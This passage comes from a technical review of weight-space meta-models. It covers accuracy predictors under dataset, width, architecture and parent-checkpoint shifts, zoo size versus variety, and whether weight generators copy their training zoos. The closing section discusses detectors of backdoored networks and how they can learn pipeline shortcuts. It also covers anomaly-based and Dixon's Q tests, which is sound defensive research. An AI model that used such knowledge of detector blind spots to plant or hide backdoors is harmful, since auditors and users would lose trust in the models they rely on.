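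Unterthiner and colleagues do not give the share of failed networks, and they report τ only for whole collections. Most MNIST networks exceed 60% accuracy, so fewer than half of that collection failed. Even the lowest score in the table is above what this two-way split can produce, but a slightly finer sorting could produce the reported scores. A meta-model that divides a zoo into k equally large groups, orders the groups correctly and orders networks at random within each group scores 1 − 1/k. Three groups give 0.67 and five give 0.80, which equals the highest cross-dataset score in the table.

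The remedy is to also report τ for the working networks alone, with a threshold for "working" set before anyone sees the predictions.

### Width and dataset, shifted separately

In a less well-known appendix, Unterthiner and colleagues change width and dataset independently. They trained 10,000 fully connected networks on CIFAR10 and another 10,000 on SVHN, with hidden layers of 8, 16, 32 or 64 units. They fitted a predictor to each of the eight groups and applied it to the other seven. Averaging their results by type of shift gives:

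| What changes | Number of transfers | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (new networks from the same group) | 8 | 0.93 |
| Width, by a factor of 2 | 12 | 0.78 |
| Width, by a factor of 4 | 8 | 0.69 |
| Width, by a factor of 8 | 4 | 0.61 |
| Dataset | 8 | 0.60 |
| Dataset and width | 24 | 0.57 |

For these small networks, an eightfold change in width hurts the predictor about as much as a new dataset does. The new width changes the distribution of weights and labels but not the task. One rule holds for all widths, but the predictor didn't learn it from networks of a single width.

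Changing both the dataset and the width lowers the average τ by only 0.03 more than changing the dataset alone. One explanation is that both shifts remove the same fine distinctions and leave a coarse signal, such as whether the network learned anything. The failed-network calculation makes this plausible, but the published scores can't confirm it.

### From small networks to ResNets

Unterthiner and colleagues tested a larger shift by applying a predictor trained on the CIFAR10 collection of the Small CNN Zoo to 216 ResNets with 32 layers, which another group had trained on colour CIFAR10 images. There are 72 networks at each of three widths, and the best reach 100% training accuracy and 93% test accuracy. The ResNets have far more layers than the Small CNN Zoo networks, so the predictor couldn't use the full set of layer statistics. It used only the 14 statistics of the final dense layer,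 which any such classifier has.

| ResNet width | τ, predictions and test accuracy | τ, predictions and training accuracy | τ, training and test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| ×2 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| ×4 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The predictor orders 64% to 80% of pairs correctly, which is better than chance but of little practical use. Ranking by training accuracy alone orders 82% to 92% of pairs correctly. The signs of the training-accuracy shortcut are strongest in the widest networks, where training and test accuracy agree least.

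These values are also rough. For 72 unrelated networks, τ varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.08. Unterthiner and colleagues mention that the makers of this collection trained each recipe with three seeds, and that networks differing only in seed generalize almost equally well. The 72 networks may therefore carry little more information than 24 unrelated ones. The standard deviation would then be about 0.15, and the score of 0.28 would be less than two standard deviations above zero.

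### A set-based encoder on both shifts

*Set-based Neural Network Encoding Without Weight Tying* (Andreis, Bedionita and colleagues, 2023) made transfer across datasets and architectures standard tasks. Its meta-model cuts each layer into chunks of equal size and uses attention to encode each chunk. It then combines the chunk codes into layer codes and the layer codes into a network code, using tags for each layer's type and depth. Training encourages permutation symmetry by penalising the encoder when it gives different outputs for a network and a reordered copy, but the architecture does not build this symmetry in.

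To test transfer across datasets, Andreis and colleagues train on one collection of the Small CNN Zoo, test on all four and report the average τ. Because this average includes the training collection, it overstates how well every method transfers. For instance, if a predictor scores 0.92 on the collection it was trained on, an average of 0.807 means it scores only about 0.77 on the other three.

They conclude that their encoder performs significantly better than the competing methods, including a neural network that reads layer statistics. Their table doesn't include the gradient-boosting predictors from 2020, but the rows of the earlier table can be averaged in the same way:

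| Training collection | Set-based encoder | Layer statistics, neural network | Layer statistics, gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.807 | 0.788 | 0.805 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.765 | 0.696 | 0.760 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.760 |
| SVHN | 0.730 | 0.709 | 0.705 |
| Average | 0.761 | 0.734 | 0.758 |

Gradient boosting on 56 summary numbers does about as well as the encoder. The two papers may have used different test networks, so small differences between their results are not meaningful. Still, there is little evidence that the encoder's richer input helps when the dataset changes and the architecture stays the same.

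For transfer across architectures, Andreis and colleagues built new zoos on MNIST, CIFAR10 and SVHN. The networks have three convolutional and two dense layers, and the meta-models trained on them had to rank networks from the Small CNN Zoo. One competitor was the neuron-graph method of Kofinas and colleagues. Another treats all the weights of a network as one unordered set, without even knowing which layer a weight belongs to. (A further graph method, by Lim and colleagues, handles mixed architectures too, but its code and data were not public.) Averaged over the nine combinations of training and test dataset, τ was:

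| Meta-model | Same dataset | Different dataset | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered set of weights | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.46 to 0.55 |
| Neuron graph | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| Set-based encoder | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.66 |

As with the fully connected networks, once the architecture is new, changing the dataset as well barely lowers the scores. The scores are also close to 0.5, which a meta-model could reach by separating failed networks from working ones and guessing the rest.

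The unordered-set model shows that even a crude ranking can reach this level. It scores 0.46, 0.46 and 0.48 on the MNIST networks when trained on each of the three zoos, and its scores on the other two test collections are just as steady. It probably learns the same simple feature from every zoo, such as the overall spread of the weights. The neuron graph scores slightly worse on average and varies far more between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.13.

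Andreis and colleagues exclude layer statistics from this comparison on the grounds that they are tied to a fixed architecture. The last-layer version used on the ResNets would have worked and would have been the most informative baseline.

Andreis and colleagues also tested the encoder on two larger shifts. After training on SVHN networks, it ranked larger networks from *Model Zoos* with a τ of 0.67 on SVHN, 0.61 on MNIST and 0.68 on CIFAR10. An earlier autoencoder, used for comparison, scored 0.45, 0.15 and 0.10. They write that this autoencoder had trained on the zoo used for testing, but its last two scores look more like those of a model that had seen only SVHN networks, so the margin is hard to interpret. On a zoo of small vision transformers trained on MNIST, the encoder scored between 0.33 and 0.46, depending on its training zoo, and the unordered-set model scored between 0.19 and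 0.20. The encoder therefore keeps some predictive ability when the architecture changes from convolutional networks to transformers, though it orders at most 73% of pairs correctly.

### Transforming weights instead of predicting a property

Meta-models that turn a trained network into a smaller one face the same shifts. *CrossGMN* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) starts with a trained teacher and a pruned copy of it, the student. Its meta-model connects the two networks' neuron graphs with extra edges, passes messages between them and outputs improved weights for the student. Ordinary distillation then trains the student to imitate the teacher's outputs.

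Dayan and colleagues score the meta-model by speed-up. They first distil the pruned student until its quality plateaus, then count how many steps the improved student needs to reach the same quality. A speed-up of 2 means it needs half as many steps, and a speed-up below 1 means it needs more. If the improved student does not reach that quality within a fixed budget, they record a failure and a speed-up of zero.

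They trained the meta-model on neural fields that store MNIST digits and applied it unchanged to fields that store Fashion MNIST images:

| Hidden layers, teacher → student | Median speed-up, MNIST | Failed, MNIST | Median speed-up, Fashion MNIST | Failed, Fashion MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, 32 → 8, 8 | 5.20 | 18% | 2.18 | 33% |
| 32, 32 → 32 | 4.07 | 7% | 3.09 | 6% |
| 32, 32 → 16 | 8.89 | 13% | 3.78 | 17% |

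The speed-ups shrink but remain useful, though the failure rate in the first row is one in three, which the median does not show. The test is also easier than applying an accuracy predictor to a new dataset, because the student's target is the teacher's own output. A new set of images therefore changes the mix of weights without changing what counts as success.

Part of the gain may not require detailed information from the teacher. In the first setting, a version without edges between the two networks still reached a speed-up of 3.18 on MNIST using only the pruned student, which already contains part of the teacher. General knowledge of how to repair a pruned network may transfer best.

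Dayan and colleagues used classifiers to test new architectures. They trained one meta-model on CIFAR10 teachers with one or two hidden layers of 16 or 32 units, all mapped to the same small student. The median speed-up was 1.28 on new teachers with these architectures, and 10% failed. An unseen wider teacher, with one layer of 64 units, gave a median of 1.38 with 11% failures, so the extra width did no visible harm. An unseen deeper teacher, with four layers of 16 units, gave a median of 0.87, meaning most of these students would have done better without the meta-model, and 17% failed.

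### Unseen vision transformers

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on their varying ViT zoo. They trained on 53 architectures with up to 48.4 million parameters and tested on six others with 2.4 to 33.5 million. All six fall within the training size range, and the training and test networks come from the same eight base checkpoints. The test therefore measures whether a meta-model can interpolate between sizes it has seen.

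Layer statistics reach a τ of 0.795, a flat graph model that works on single neurons reaches 0.577, and the best hierarchical model reaches 0.863. The hierarchical model's lead is larger in R², where the scores are 0.554, 0.491 and 0.962 in the same order. Memory limits forced Kalogeropoulos and colleagues to keep the flat model small, so its low score doesn't show that neuron graphs transfer badly. On a zoo of much smaller transformers, a flat model with eight layers instead of two performed about as well as the hierarchical one. The paper gives no comparable scores for new runs of the 53 familiar architectures, so it is unknown how much the unfamiliar architecture itself lowers the scores.

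An appendix goes outside the size range, with nine architectures between 60.3 and 85.9 million parameters:

| Meta-model | τ, familiar sizes | R², familiar sizes | τ, larger networks | R², larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.795 | 0.554 | 0.445 | −1.112 |
| Flat graph model | 0.577 | 0.491 | 0.079 | −2.444 |
| Three-level hierarchical model | 0.849 | 0.941 | 0.207 | 0.046 |

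The order of the methods reverses here. Layer statistics now rank networks best, and the hierarchical model ranks only 60% of pairs correctly. But the hierarchical model is the only one with a positive R², because its predictions are about as spread out as the true accuracies, while those from layer statistics are too spread out. This excess spread is the stretching error described earlier, now combined with real ranking mistakes.

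The distribution of labels also shifts here. The larger networks average 83% accuracy, compared with 55% in the training set, and 64% of them are more accurate than any test network of familiar size. A meta-model therefore has to extrapolate in both size and accuracy, and the results don't separate the two. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues call this a stress test and say that generalizing to much larger architectures is outside the scope of their work. That is reasonable for a method paper, but an auditor would usually have to train a meta-model on small networks and apply it to large ones.

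### A new pretrained parent

The most damaging shift in these tests leaves both the architecture and the dataset alone. In their fixed-size ViT zoo, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues removed every network fine-tuned from one of the five base checkpoints, trained on the rest and then tested on the removed networks:

| Meta-model | τ, familiar parents pooled | τ, average within a familiar parent | τ, unseen parent |
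|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.855 | 0.600 | 0.003 |
| Flat graph model | 0.821 | 0.627 | 0.109 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.885 | 0.802 | 0.203 |

All these networks share one architecture and were fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 with settings from the same grid. Yet layer statistics rank the descendants of the unseen parent no better than chance, and R² is negative for all three methods. This is probably because fine-tuned networks often stay close to their parent, and a meta-model has no training examples of how small weight changes from a new parent affect the property being predicted.

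The middle column shows that pooling made the task look easier than it was, even with familiar parents. Part of the pooled τ comes from knowing which parents tend to have accurate descendants, just as telling failed networks from the rest raises τ in the Small CNN Zoo. With layer statistics, most of the drop comes from a single parent with contrastive pretraining, on which τ is −0.09, compared with 0.79 to 0.88 on the other three.

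Kalogeropoulos and colleagues held out only one parent, and holding out a different one might have given a milder result. But the test shows that the good scores on unseen architectures depend on familiar parents.

### Where simple statistics hold up, and what cannot be compared

Layer statistics transfer relatively well when the networks start from fresh random weights and only the dataset changes, and they rank larger ViTs better than either graph model does. This may be because 56 numbers, or a few hundred for a deeper network, leave less room to fit details of one zoo. Layer statistics do worst with a new parent, because the parent strongly affects them. Richer models are clearly better within the size range they were trained on, and also at predicting accuracy values for larger networks.

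The results don't support a single ranking of the shifts by how much they reduce performance. A τ of 0.60 on the Small CNN Zoo, where many networks failed, isn't comparable to 0.60 among ViTs, where the test set includes five checkpoints from each run and part of the score may come from training stage. Andreis and colleagues average over both familiar and unfamiliar datasets, and a distillation speed-up can't be converted into τ. Only comparisons within one study are reasonably safe, such as those between width and dataset shifts in the fully connected networks, or between familiar and unseen parents in the ViTs.

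None of these experiments changes only the ranges or combinations of training settings while keeping the architecture, dataset and starting weights fixed. A meta-model that detects which optimizer was used, instead of how good the network is, would fail most visibly on that test.

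## More networks or more varied networks

A natural response to these failures is to train the meta-model on a more varied zoo, one that covers a wider range of generating factors and combines them more freely. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A meta-model can use a shortcut only if some generating factor is associated with the label in its zoo.
2. Varying that factor independently of the label removes the association.
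3. The zoo still has enough networks with each setting for the meta-model to learn what else predicts the label.
4. The networks it reads later lie within the range that the zoo covers.

A shortcut needs an association by definition, but a meta-model can also fail without any shortcut. Unterthiner and colleagues trained each of their predictors for fully connected networks on a single width, so width could not be associated with accuracy. Yet τ fell from 0.93 to 0.61 when the width changed by a factor of eight. A zoo with more widths might well help here, but only by giving the predictor examples of them to learn from.

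Varying a factor independently of the label is often impossible, because the factor may affect the label. A zoo's builder can choose the optimizer but not the resulting accuracy. If Adam trains better networks than SGD under most settings, the optimizer will still be associated with accuracy even when it is crossed with every other factor. The builder could balance the zoo afterwards, but this wastes trained networks. In the earlier toy zoo of 500 Adam and 500 SGD networks, where 90% of the Adam networks and 10% of the SGD networks are good, balancing means keeping 50 good and 50 bad networks for each optimizer and discarding the other 800. The association is easier to avoid with backdoors, since the builder decides which networks to poison and can pair each with a clean network that otherwise matches it.

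More variety also means fewer networks per combination of settings in a zoo of a given size. Five factors with four values each have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, so a zoo of 2,000 networks has about two per combination, although it has 500 for each value of a single factor. Those 500 may be enough if each factor affects the weights in the same way whatever the other settings are, but the meta-model also needs many examples of the combinations if, say, the optimizer's effect depends on the learning rate and the architecture.

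The last premise is the hardest to check, because an auditor rarely knows the range that a stranger's networks come from. Varying one factor in the training networks does not protect a meta-model against a change in another. In the vision transformer tests of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, training on the descendants of several pretrained parents did not prepare any of the meta-models for a new parent.

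### More objects or more networks per object

Neural fields are small networks that each store one image or shape, which makes it easy to vary the training data while keeping the number of networks fixed. In *Improved Generalization of Weight Space Networks via Augmentations*, Shamsian, Navon and colleagues (2024) call each network fitted to an object a "view" of it. They built several training sets of 10,000 fields, ranging from 10,000 images with one view each to 1,000 images with ten views each. The meta-model, which had to classify the stored image, was about equally accurate with all of them, so adding another view of an existing image helped about as much as adding a new image.

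Another of their experiments suggests why. They trained on one to nine views per Fashion MNIST image, then tested on new views of the training images and on views of new images. Accuracy was only slightly higher for the training images, so most of the difficulty seems to come from unfamiliar weights. Both accuracies were still rising at nine views, though more slowly.

Extra seeds may not be able to replace extra recipes in every zoo. In these experiments the label is the image's class, which doesn't depend on the random initialisation, so extra seeds train the meta-model to ignore the initialisation. When the label is accuracy, a meta-model may score well by recognising the recipe, and ten more seeds of the same recipe don't penalise this shortcut.

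Extra views also don't eliminate overfitting. *Data Augmentations in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) compares one and ten views per object on ModelNet40, a collection of 3D shapes, with two different meta-models. With one view, overfitting began after 5–10% of the training steps. Ten views narrowed the gap between training and test error but did not close it, and they took a lot of computing time to produce. Using a smaller meta-model doesn't solve the problem either. In tests by Shamsian and colleagues, the largest version overfitted but still performed best on test data, which suggests that the data limited performance.

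Augmentation is a cheaper way to get more views. In a field with sine activations, one can use the identity

sin(z + kπ) = (−1)ᵏ sin(z)

to add kπ to the biases of a layer and, if k is odd, flip the signs of its outgoing weights. The function stays the same. Shamsian and colleagues also adapt MixUp, which blends two training examples and their labels:

v = λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂ and y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

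Here v₁ and v₂ are weight vectors, y₁ and y₂ are their class labels, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Independently trained networks rarely have their neurons in the same order, so one version first reorders the second network's neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to the first's. Shamsian and colleagues report that their augmentations raise accuracy by up to 18%, comparable to the gain from ten times as much training data.

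These augmentation methods add weight vectors but no new training recipes. A copy of a network with flipped signs has the same optimizer, training data and label as the original, so augmentation can't separate two factors that are confounded in the zoo.

### One zoo or two, at equal size

The most direct test of size against composition uses SANE, the autoencoder that reads a network as a sequence of tokens and can generate new ones. Falk, Schürholt and Borth (2025), in *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning*, trained it on ResNet-18 networks from a CIFAR-10 zoo, from a CIFAR-100 zoo, or from both. They then generated networks for these two datasets and for three that SANE had not seen: TinyImageNet (200 classes of everyday images), SVHN and EuroSAT (satellite images). The table gives the accuracy of the generated networks in percent:

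| SANE trained on | Networks | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | SVHN and EuroSAT, mean | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 zoo | 100 | 30.2 | 14.9 | 8.5 | 31 | 23.3 |
| CIFAR-100 zoo | 100 | 18.5 | 8.1 | 4.8 | 25 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-10 zoo | 200 | 60.1 | 21.2 | 14.7 | 60 | 43.2 |
| CIFAR-100 zoo | 200 | 55.0 | 29.0 | 24.8 | 53 | 43.0 |
| Both zoos | 200 | 62.5 | 32.0 | 27.2 | 63 | 49.5 |

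The paper's main result is an average improvement of 29.65 points from training on both zoos, but this compares 200 mixed networks with 100 from a single zoo. The equal-size comparison in the appendix shows that most of the gain comes from having more networks. Doubling a single zoo raises the average by about 23 points, and mixing the two zoos at the same size adds only about 6 more.

Even those 6 points come partly from choosing the wrong zoo. The CIFAR-10 zoo does badly on the datasets with many classes, and the CIFAR-100 zoo does worse on those with ten. Always picking the better single zoo for the task would reduce the mixture's lead to only 2 to 3 points. The standard deviations that Falk and colleagues report describe the spread among generated networks, not how much the averages would change if SANE were trained again on another 200 networks, so a difference of 2 to 3 points is suggestive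 at best.

Some of the 23-point effect of using more networks may come from longer training. Falk and colleagues trained for 60 epochs regardless of the number of networks, so doubling the number of networks also roughly doubled the number of training updates.

They also varied both quantities together, with 50 to 300 networks from one, two or three zoos. Adding networks from a single zoo stopped helping earlier than adding networks from several. With few networks, though, using more zoos made the results worse, apparently because splitting the networks among more zoos left too few examples from the harder datasets.

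These experiments cover a fairly narrow range of networks. Falk and colleagues list architecture, training data and hyperparameters as sources of diversity, but they vary only the training data. Each ResNet-18 zoo uses one recipe with many seeds, so the mixture has two recipes.

For small convolutional networks, the choice of zoo mattered more than mixing zoos. When SANE was trained on 200 MNIST networks, the networks it generated averaged 61.1% accuracy over four datasets. With 200 SVHN networks the average was 72.9%, and with all 400 it was 73.3%. Even for generating MNIST networks, the SVHN zoo alone was nearly as good as the mixture (83.4% against 85.0%). This may be because harder training data produces more useful filters.

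Mixing zoos also required a change to SANE. The original normalized the reconstruction error layer by layer, which assumes that every network has the same layers. Falk and colleagues normalize it token by token and ignore the padding. They report beating the original SANE by about 15 points on TinyImageNet, but most of that lead remains without mixing. With the new normalization, SANE reaches 24.8% when trained on the CIFAR-100 zoo alone and 27.2% when trained on the mixture.

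### What "zero-shot" means in these results

Falk and colleagues describe the results as zero-shot because the generated networks are not trained any further. The method still needs trained networks and validation images from the target task. SANE samples around five networks already trained on that task, and where no zoo exists for it, Falk and colleagues train the five themselves for 25 epochs. They then update the batch-normalization statistics of 200 candidates and keep the ten that do best on the validation images.

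Keeping the best 10 of 200 candidates can raise the score considerably. If the candidates' accuracies follow a bell curve, the top 5% average about two standard deviations above the mean, so a standard deviation of 5 points would add about 10 points to the score. A version of SANE whose candidates vary more would gain more from this selection, even if its average candidate were no better.

The five examples are also probably better classifiers than the networks generated from them. Fully trained networks in the CIFAR-10 zoo average 92.1% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for the best generated ones. The experiment therefore measures how well SANE can decode new networks near examples from an unfamiliar task. This is a fair test of how well its learned representation generalizes, but it doesn't show whether SANE can solve a task for which no trained network exists.

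With a single zoo of 100 CIFAR-10 networks, the generated SVHN networks scored 18.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.0. This is about the share of SVHN's largest class, so all ten selected networks probably predict that class for every image. If so, the rise to 53.9% with the mixed zoo starts from networks that cannot recognize digits.

### More tasks for a weight generator

In *Diffusion-Based Neural Network Weights Generation*, Bedionita, Andreis and colleagues (2025) give their generator a few images per class from the target dataset instead of example networks. An autoencoder compresses the weights of the training networks into codes, and another network summarises the images. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into data step by step, learns to produce codes that suit the summary. The decoder then turns a code into weights.

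To measure the effect of zoo size, they drew 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 subsets of ImageNet with ten classes each and trained a small classifier on each subset. These classifiers read features from a fixed image encoder that somebody else had pretrained. For each new dataset, Bedionita and colleagues sampled 50 classifiers and averaged the accuracy of the best five:

| Subsets in the zoo | Form of the classifier | Weights and biases to generate | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
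|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Two layers, 256 hidden units | About 134,000 | 39.6% | 44.7% |
| 10,000 | Two layers, 128 hidden units | About 67,000 | 42.2% | 64.8% |
| 20,000 | One layer | About 5,000 | 52.6% | 80.5% |

Bedionita and colleagues conclude that more pretraining datasets make the method generalize better, but the classifiers also shrank as the zoo grew. The generator trained on 20,000 subsets had to produce about 26 times fewer numbers per classifier than the one trained on 5,000. Its classifiers also had only one layer, so they had no hidden neurons whose order could vary. Bedionita and colleagues remark that one-layer and two-layer classifiers generalize similarly on other datasets, but this applies to classifiers trained in the ordinary way and doesn't show that the two kinds are equally easy to generate.

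Size and variety also rise together in this experiment, because every added classifier comes with a new task. However, the tasks added in larger zoos only recombine familiar classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each class already appears in about 50 of the 5,000 subsets.

Whole networks transferred much less well. After training on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the generator produced SVHN networks with 18.8% accuracy (again about the share of the largest class) and STL-10 networks with 16.2%. After training on SVHN and STL-10 networks, it reached 36.6% on MNIST and 18.0% on CIFAR-10. Guessing gives about 10%, and the same method reached 31% to 84% on datasets it had trained on. Results were better for MobileNetV3, a larger network, at 35% to 67% on four unseen datasets. However, all of the MobileNetV3 networks had been fine-tuned from one pretrained model, and ordinary fine-tuning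 still reached 94% to 99%.

Bedionita and colleagues also added a meta-model that predicts accuracy from weights, to help find the best generated networks. This raised the networks' accuracy in all four cases on familiar datasets, for example from 61.8% to 66.0% on SVHN, but lowered it in all four cases on unseen datasets, most of all on MNIST, where it fell from 36.6% to 30.2%. Most of these changes are larger than the reported standard deviations. The drop on unseen datasets is consistent with accuracy predictors' poorer performance on such datasets.

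### Public models instead of built zoos

If variety is what matters, model hubs should be an excellent source of training data. For *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025), Falk, Schürholt and colleagues downloaded 2,000 computer vision models from Hugging Face, with 171 billion weights in total, and trained a modified SANE on them. They kept any model that loaded properly and that their software could split into tokens. About half the models seem to have been trained on versions of ImageNet, and the rest come with no information about their training data.

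They also trained on subsets with a single family of architectures, and in every case generated ResNet-18 networks:

| Public models used | Models | Tokens | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets only | 360 | 35 million | 10.7% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| ConvNeXts only (a newer convolutional design) | 306 | 100 million | 21.7% | 15.0% | 9.1% |
| Vision transformers only | 2,000 | 590 million | 31.4% | 32.2% | 20.1% |
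| All vision models | 2,000 | 740 million | 40.7% | 26.2% | 21.5% |

Surprisingly, the ResNet collection is useless for making ResNets, while the vision transformers work fairly well. The amount of data, which Falk and colleagues give as the reason and measure in tokens because the models differ so much in size, can't fully explain this. In the earlier equal-size comparison, 200 networks from the CIFAR-10 zoo supplied only 10 million tokens of a similar length, and SANE still generated CIFAR-10 networks with 60% accuracy. SANE changed between the two papers, but another likely reason is that public ResNets differ in depth, width and training, so 360 of them contain few examples of any one kind.

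The last two rows come closest to an equal-size test of mixing architectures. Both collections have the same number of models, although the mixed one has a quarter more tokens. Mixing raises accuracy by 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1 point on TinyImageNet, but lowers it by 6 points on CIFAR-100. This is weak evidence that varying the architecture helps.

Falk and colleagues compared their larger version, trained on public models, with SANE trained on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 zoos. Training on public models produced worse networks for CIFAR-10 but better ones for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, SVHN and EuroSAT. The researchers conclude that curated zoos are not essential, which is reasonable for generating networks like these. The comparison doesn't show whether the advantage comes from the variety of the models or the number of weights.

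The method works less well on harder tasks. For ImageNet-1k, Falk and colleagues generated networks with 25 different architectures, and all performed at or slightly above chance before fine-tuning. After a few epochs of fine-tuning, they outperformed networks trained from scratch for equally long. GPT-2, a language model, also learned faster at first with generated weights than with standard initialization, although the collection contained only vision models. Falk and colleagues interpret this as generalization to another kind of data. The generated weights could also simply have a good scale in each layer, and a control using random weights with the same layer variances would help distinguish the two explanations.

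Public models are useful for training a meta-model that predicts properties because they resemble the networks an auditor will meet far more closely than a purpose-built zoo does. But without training records, nobody can check which factors are confounded with the label or with one another. Many of the 2,000 models may also descend from a few popular base checkpoints, which would make the collection less varied than its size suggests.

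### Do weight generators copy their zoo?

High accuracy in a generated network is poor evidence that the generator has learned anything general, because a copy of a good network from the training set is just as accurate. *Generative Modeling of Weights* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested four generators for such copying. Hyper-Representations is the autoencoder that came before SANE. G.pt is a diffusion model that takes starting weights and a target loss, and outputs trained weights. HyperDiffusion generates neural fields that store 3D shapes. P-diff generates part of a network. In this test, that part was the last two batch-normalization layers of a ResNet-18, and P-diff was trained on 300 checkpoints from consecutive steps of one run.

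For each generated network, they measured the distance to the nearest network in the training set. For comparison, they measured how far each training network is from its own nearest neighbour:

| Generator | Networks it makes | Training network to nearest other | Generated network to nearest training network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | SVHN classifiers | 50.0 | 8.1 |
| G.pt | MNIST classifiers | 3.6 | 2.3 |
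| HyperDiffusion | Fields storing aeroplane shapes | 109.5 | 7.0 |
| P-diff | Parts of CIFAR-100 classifiers | 0.3 | 5.4 |

A newly trained network would be about as far from the training set as the training networks are from each other. The networks generated by Hyper-Representations and HyperDiffusion are much closer to the training set, while those generated by G.pt are only about a third closer.

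Similar weights can still behave differently, so Zeng and colleagues also compared mistakes. If I₁ and I₂ are the sets of test images that two classifiers get wrong, their similarity is

|I₁ ∩ I₂| / |I₁ ∪ I₂|

Two classifiers that each make 100 mistakes and share 60 of them have a similarity of 60/140, or 0.43, because they make 140 distinct mistakes between them. A generated network counts as novel if its highest similarity to any training network is low. Inaccurate networks can also be novel by this measure, so Zeng and colleagues compared the generated networks with copies of training networks, adding random noise until the copies were about as novel. For Hyper-Representations and G.pt, the noisy copies were often at least as accurate as the generated networks. HyperDiffusion also did no better than noise on a corresponding measure for shapes.

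P-diff beat the noise baseline, and the networks it generated were more accurate than its training checkpoints. Zeng and colleagues found that its generated values cluster around the average of the training values. They also averaged 16 random checkpoints, and the result matched p-diff in accuracy and novelty. This works because the checkpoints all come from one stretch of one training run. When Falk and colleagues averaged independent networks from their zoos, accuracy fell as the number of networks rose, even after they had aligned the neurons. P-diff thus looks novel mainly because its zoo has so little variety. Its training checkpoints are 6.9 apart on average, compared with 46.1 for networks trained from scratch with different seeds.

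Zeng and colleagues tried several remedies that reduce copying in image generators. They trained the other three generators for a half or a third of the usual time, made them larger and smaller, and added dropout or noise. None of these changes made the generated networks much more novel without making them worse. For HyperDiffusion, they augmented the training data with copies of each field whose neurons had been reordered. With one copy per field, it no longer produced recognisable shapes, and with three its training failed to converge. A classifier can learn to ignore neuron order, but a generator has to produce some consistent order, and each reordering gives it another one to learn.

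A bigger zoo might help, but no experiment has tested one too large to memorize. All four generators have more parameters than there are numbers in their training sets, from about 5 times as many for G.pt to 31 times for Hyper-Representations, and even the smallest versions that Zeng and colleagues tried had more. The number of examples can't be the only cause of the copying, because an image diffusion model trained on 2,749 pictures of flowers produced new pictures, while HyperDiffusion copied its 2,749 fields. Zeng and colleagues estimate that weights vary in many more independent directions than images do, but they leave open whether this causes the copying.

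They also caution that other methods may behave differently, and the four they tested do not include SANE or the generator of Bedionita and colleagues. SANE trains only on CIFAR networks but can make networks that classify satellite images, which copying the training zoo cannot easily explain. However, it samples around five networks that already classify satellite images, so it could be making imperfect copies of those. Testing this would require measuring how far the generated networks are from the five examples and comparing them with noisy copies of those examples, which Falk and colleagues did not do. The generator of Bedionita and colleagues is given no network for the target task, so its 80.5% on STL-10 can't come from copying one, although it could be reusing classifiers for similar ImageNet classes.

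## Fine-tuned and backdoored models: detectors under shift

Researchers who train backdoor detectors make the backdoored networks themselves, because they can't look up whether a network someone else trained contains a backdoor, whereas they can measure its accuracy with test images. The survey *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers building such detectors typically assume they already have both poisoned and clean models.

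Detectors of altered networks are especially likely to learn shortcuts, because the label records which of two pipelines produced a network, and any difference between the pipelines predicts it. Suppose a researcher trains 1,000 clean networks for 50 epochs, then makes altered copies by training them for five more epochs on tampered data. The altered networks end up further from their starting weights. A detector that measures only this distance might separate the two groups perfectly, but it would also flag clean networks that had been trained for longer. Testing it on more networks from the same two pipelines would not reveal the mistake.

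*MLDS* (2021) compares normal and backdoored networks for five types of task. Simple classifiers, trained on 800 networks of each kind, separated the two with high accuracy for four of the tasks but not for the fifth. All the normal networks come from one dataset and all the backdoored ones from another, so an unnoticed difference in how the datasets were produced could explain the success, and this is hard to rule out afterwards. The lower accuracy on the fifth task is weak evidence against this explanation, because a difference in the optimizer, for example, would probably have helped on that task too.

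### Detectors that need no altered examples

A detector trained only on clean networks can't learn the quirks of a particular set of altered ones. *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (2022), which uses face recognition as its test case, trains a set of networks on clean data and fits a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves, to the weights of one or more selected layers. A network counts as suspicious if its weights are improbable under this distribution. The method assumes nothing about the trigger's size, location or type.

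However, any unfamiliar training recipe can look like tampering. If all the clean networks were trained with weak weight decay and an honest outsider used strong weight decay, the outsider's smaller weights might also be improbable. The paper proposes the method for networks that were trained by a third party or downloaded. A client who pays for training can at least prescribe the recipe, but someone who downloads a network usually can't.

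Another option is to compare the classes within a single network. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* describes a method that checks whether the last-layer weights of one class stand out from those of the others. It uses Dixon's Q test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values:

Q = gap / range

Suppose the average last-layer weight is between 0.00 and 0.04 for nine classes and 0.12 for the tenth. Then Q = (0.12 − 0.04)/(0.12 − 0.00) ≈ 0.67, which exceeds the usual threshold of about 0.47 for ten values. Multiplying all ten averages by a positive constant, or adding the same number to each, leaves Q unchanged. Weight decay that shrinks every class's weights by the same factor therefore does not affect this test, but it could easily change the result of a test with a fixed threshold, like the one for last-layer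 biases in the Small CNN Zoo. However, if one class supplies most of the training images, the weights for that class may also stand out in a network without a backdoor.

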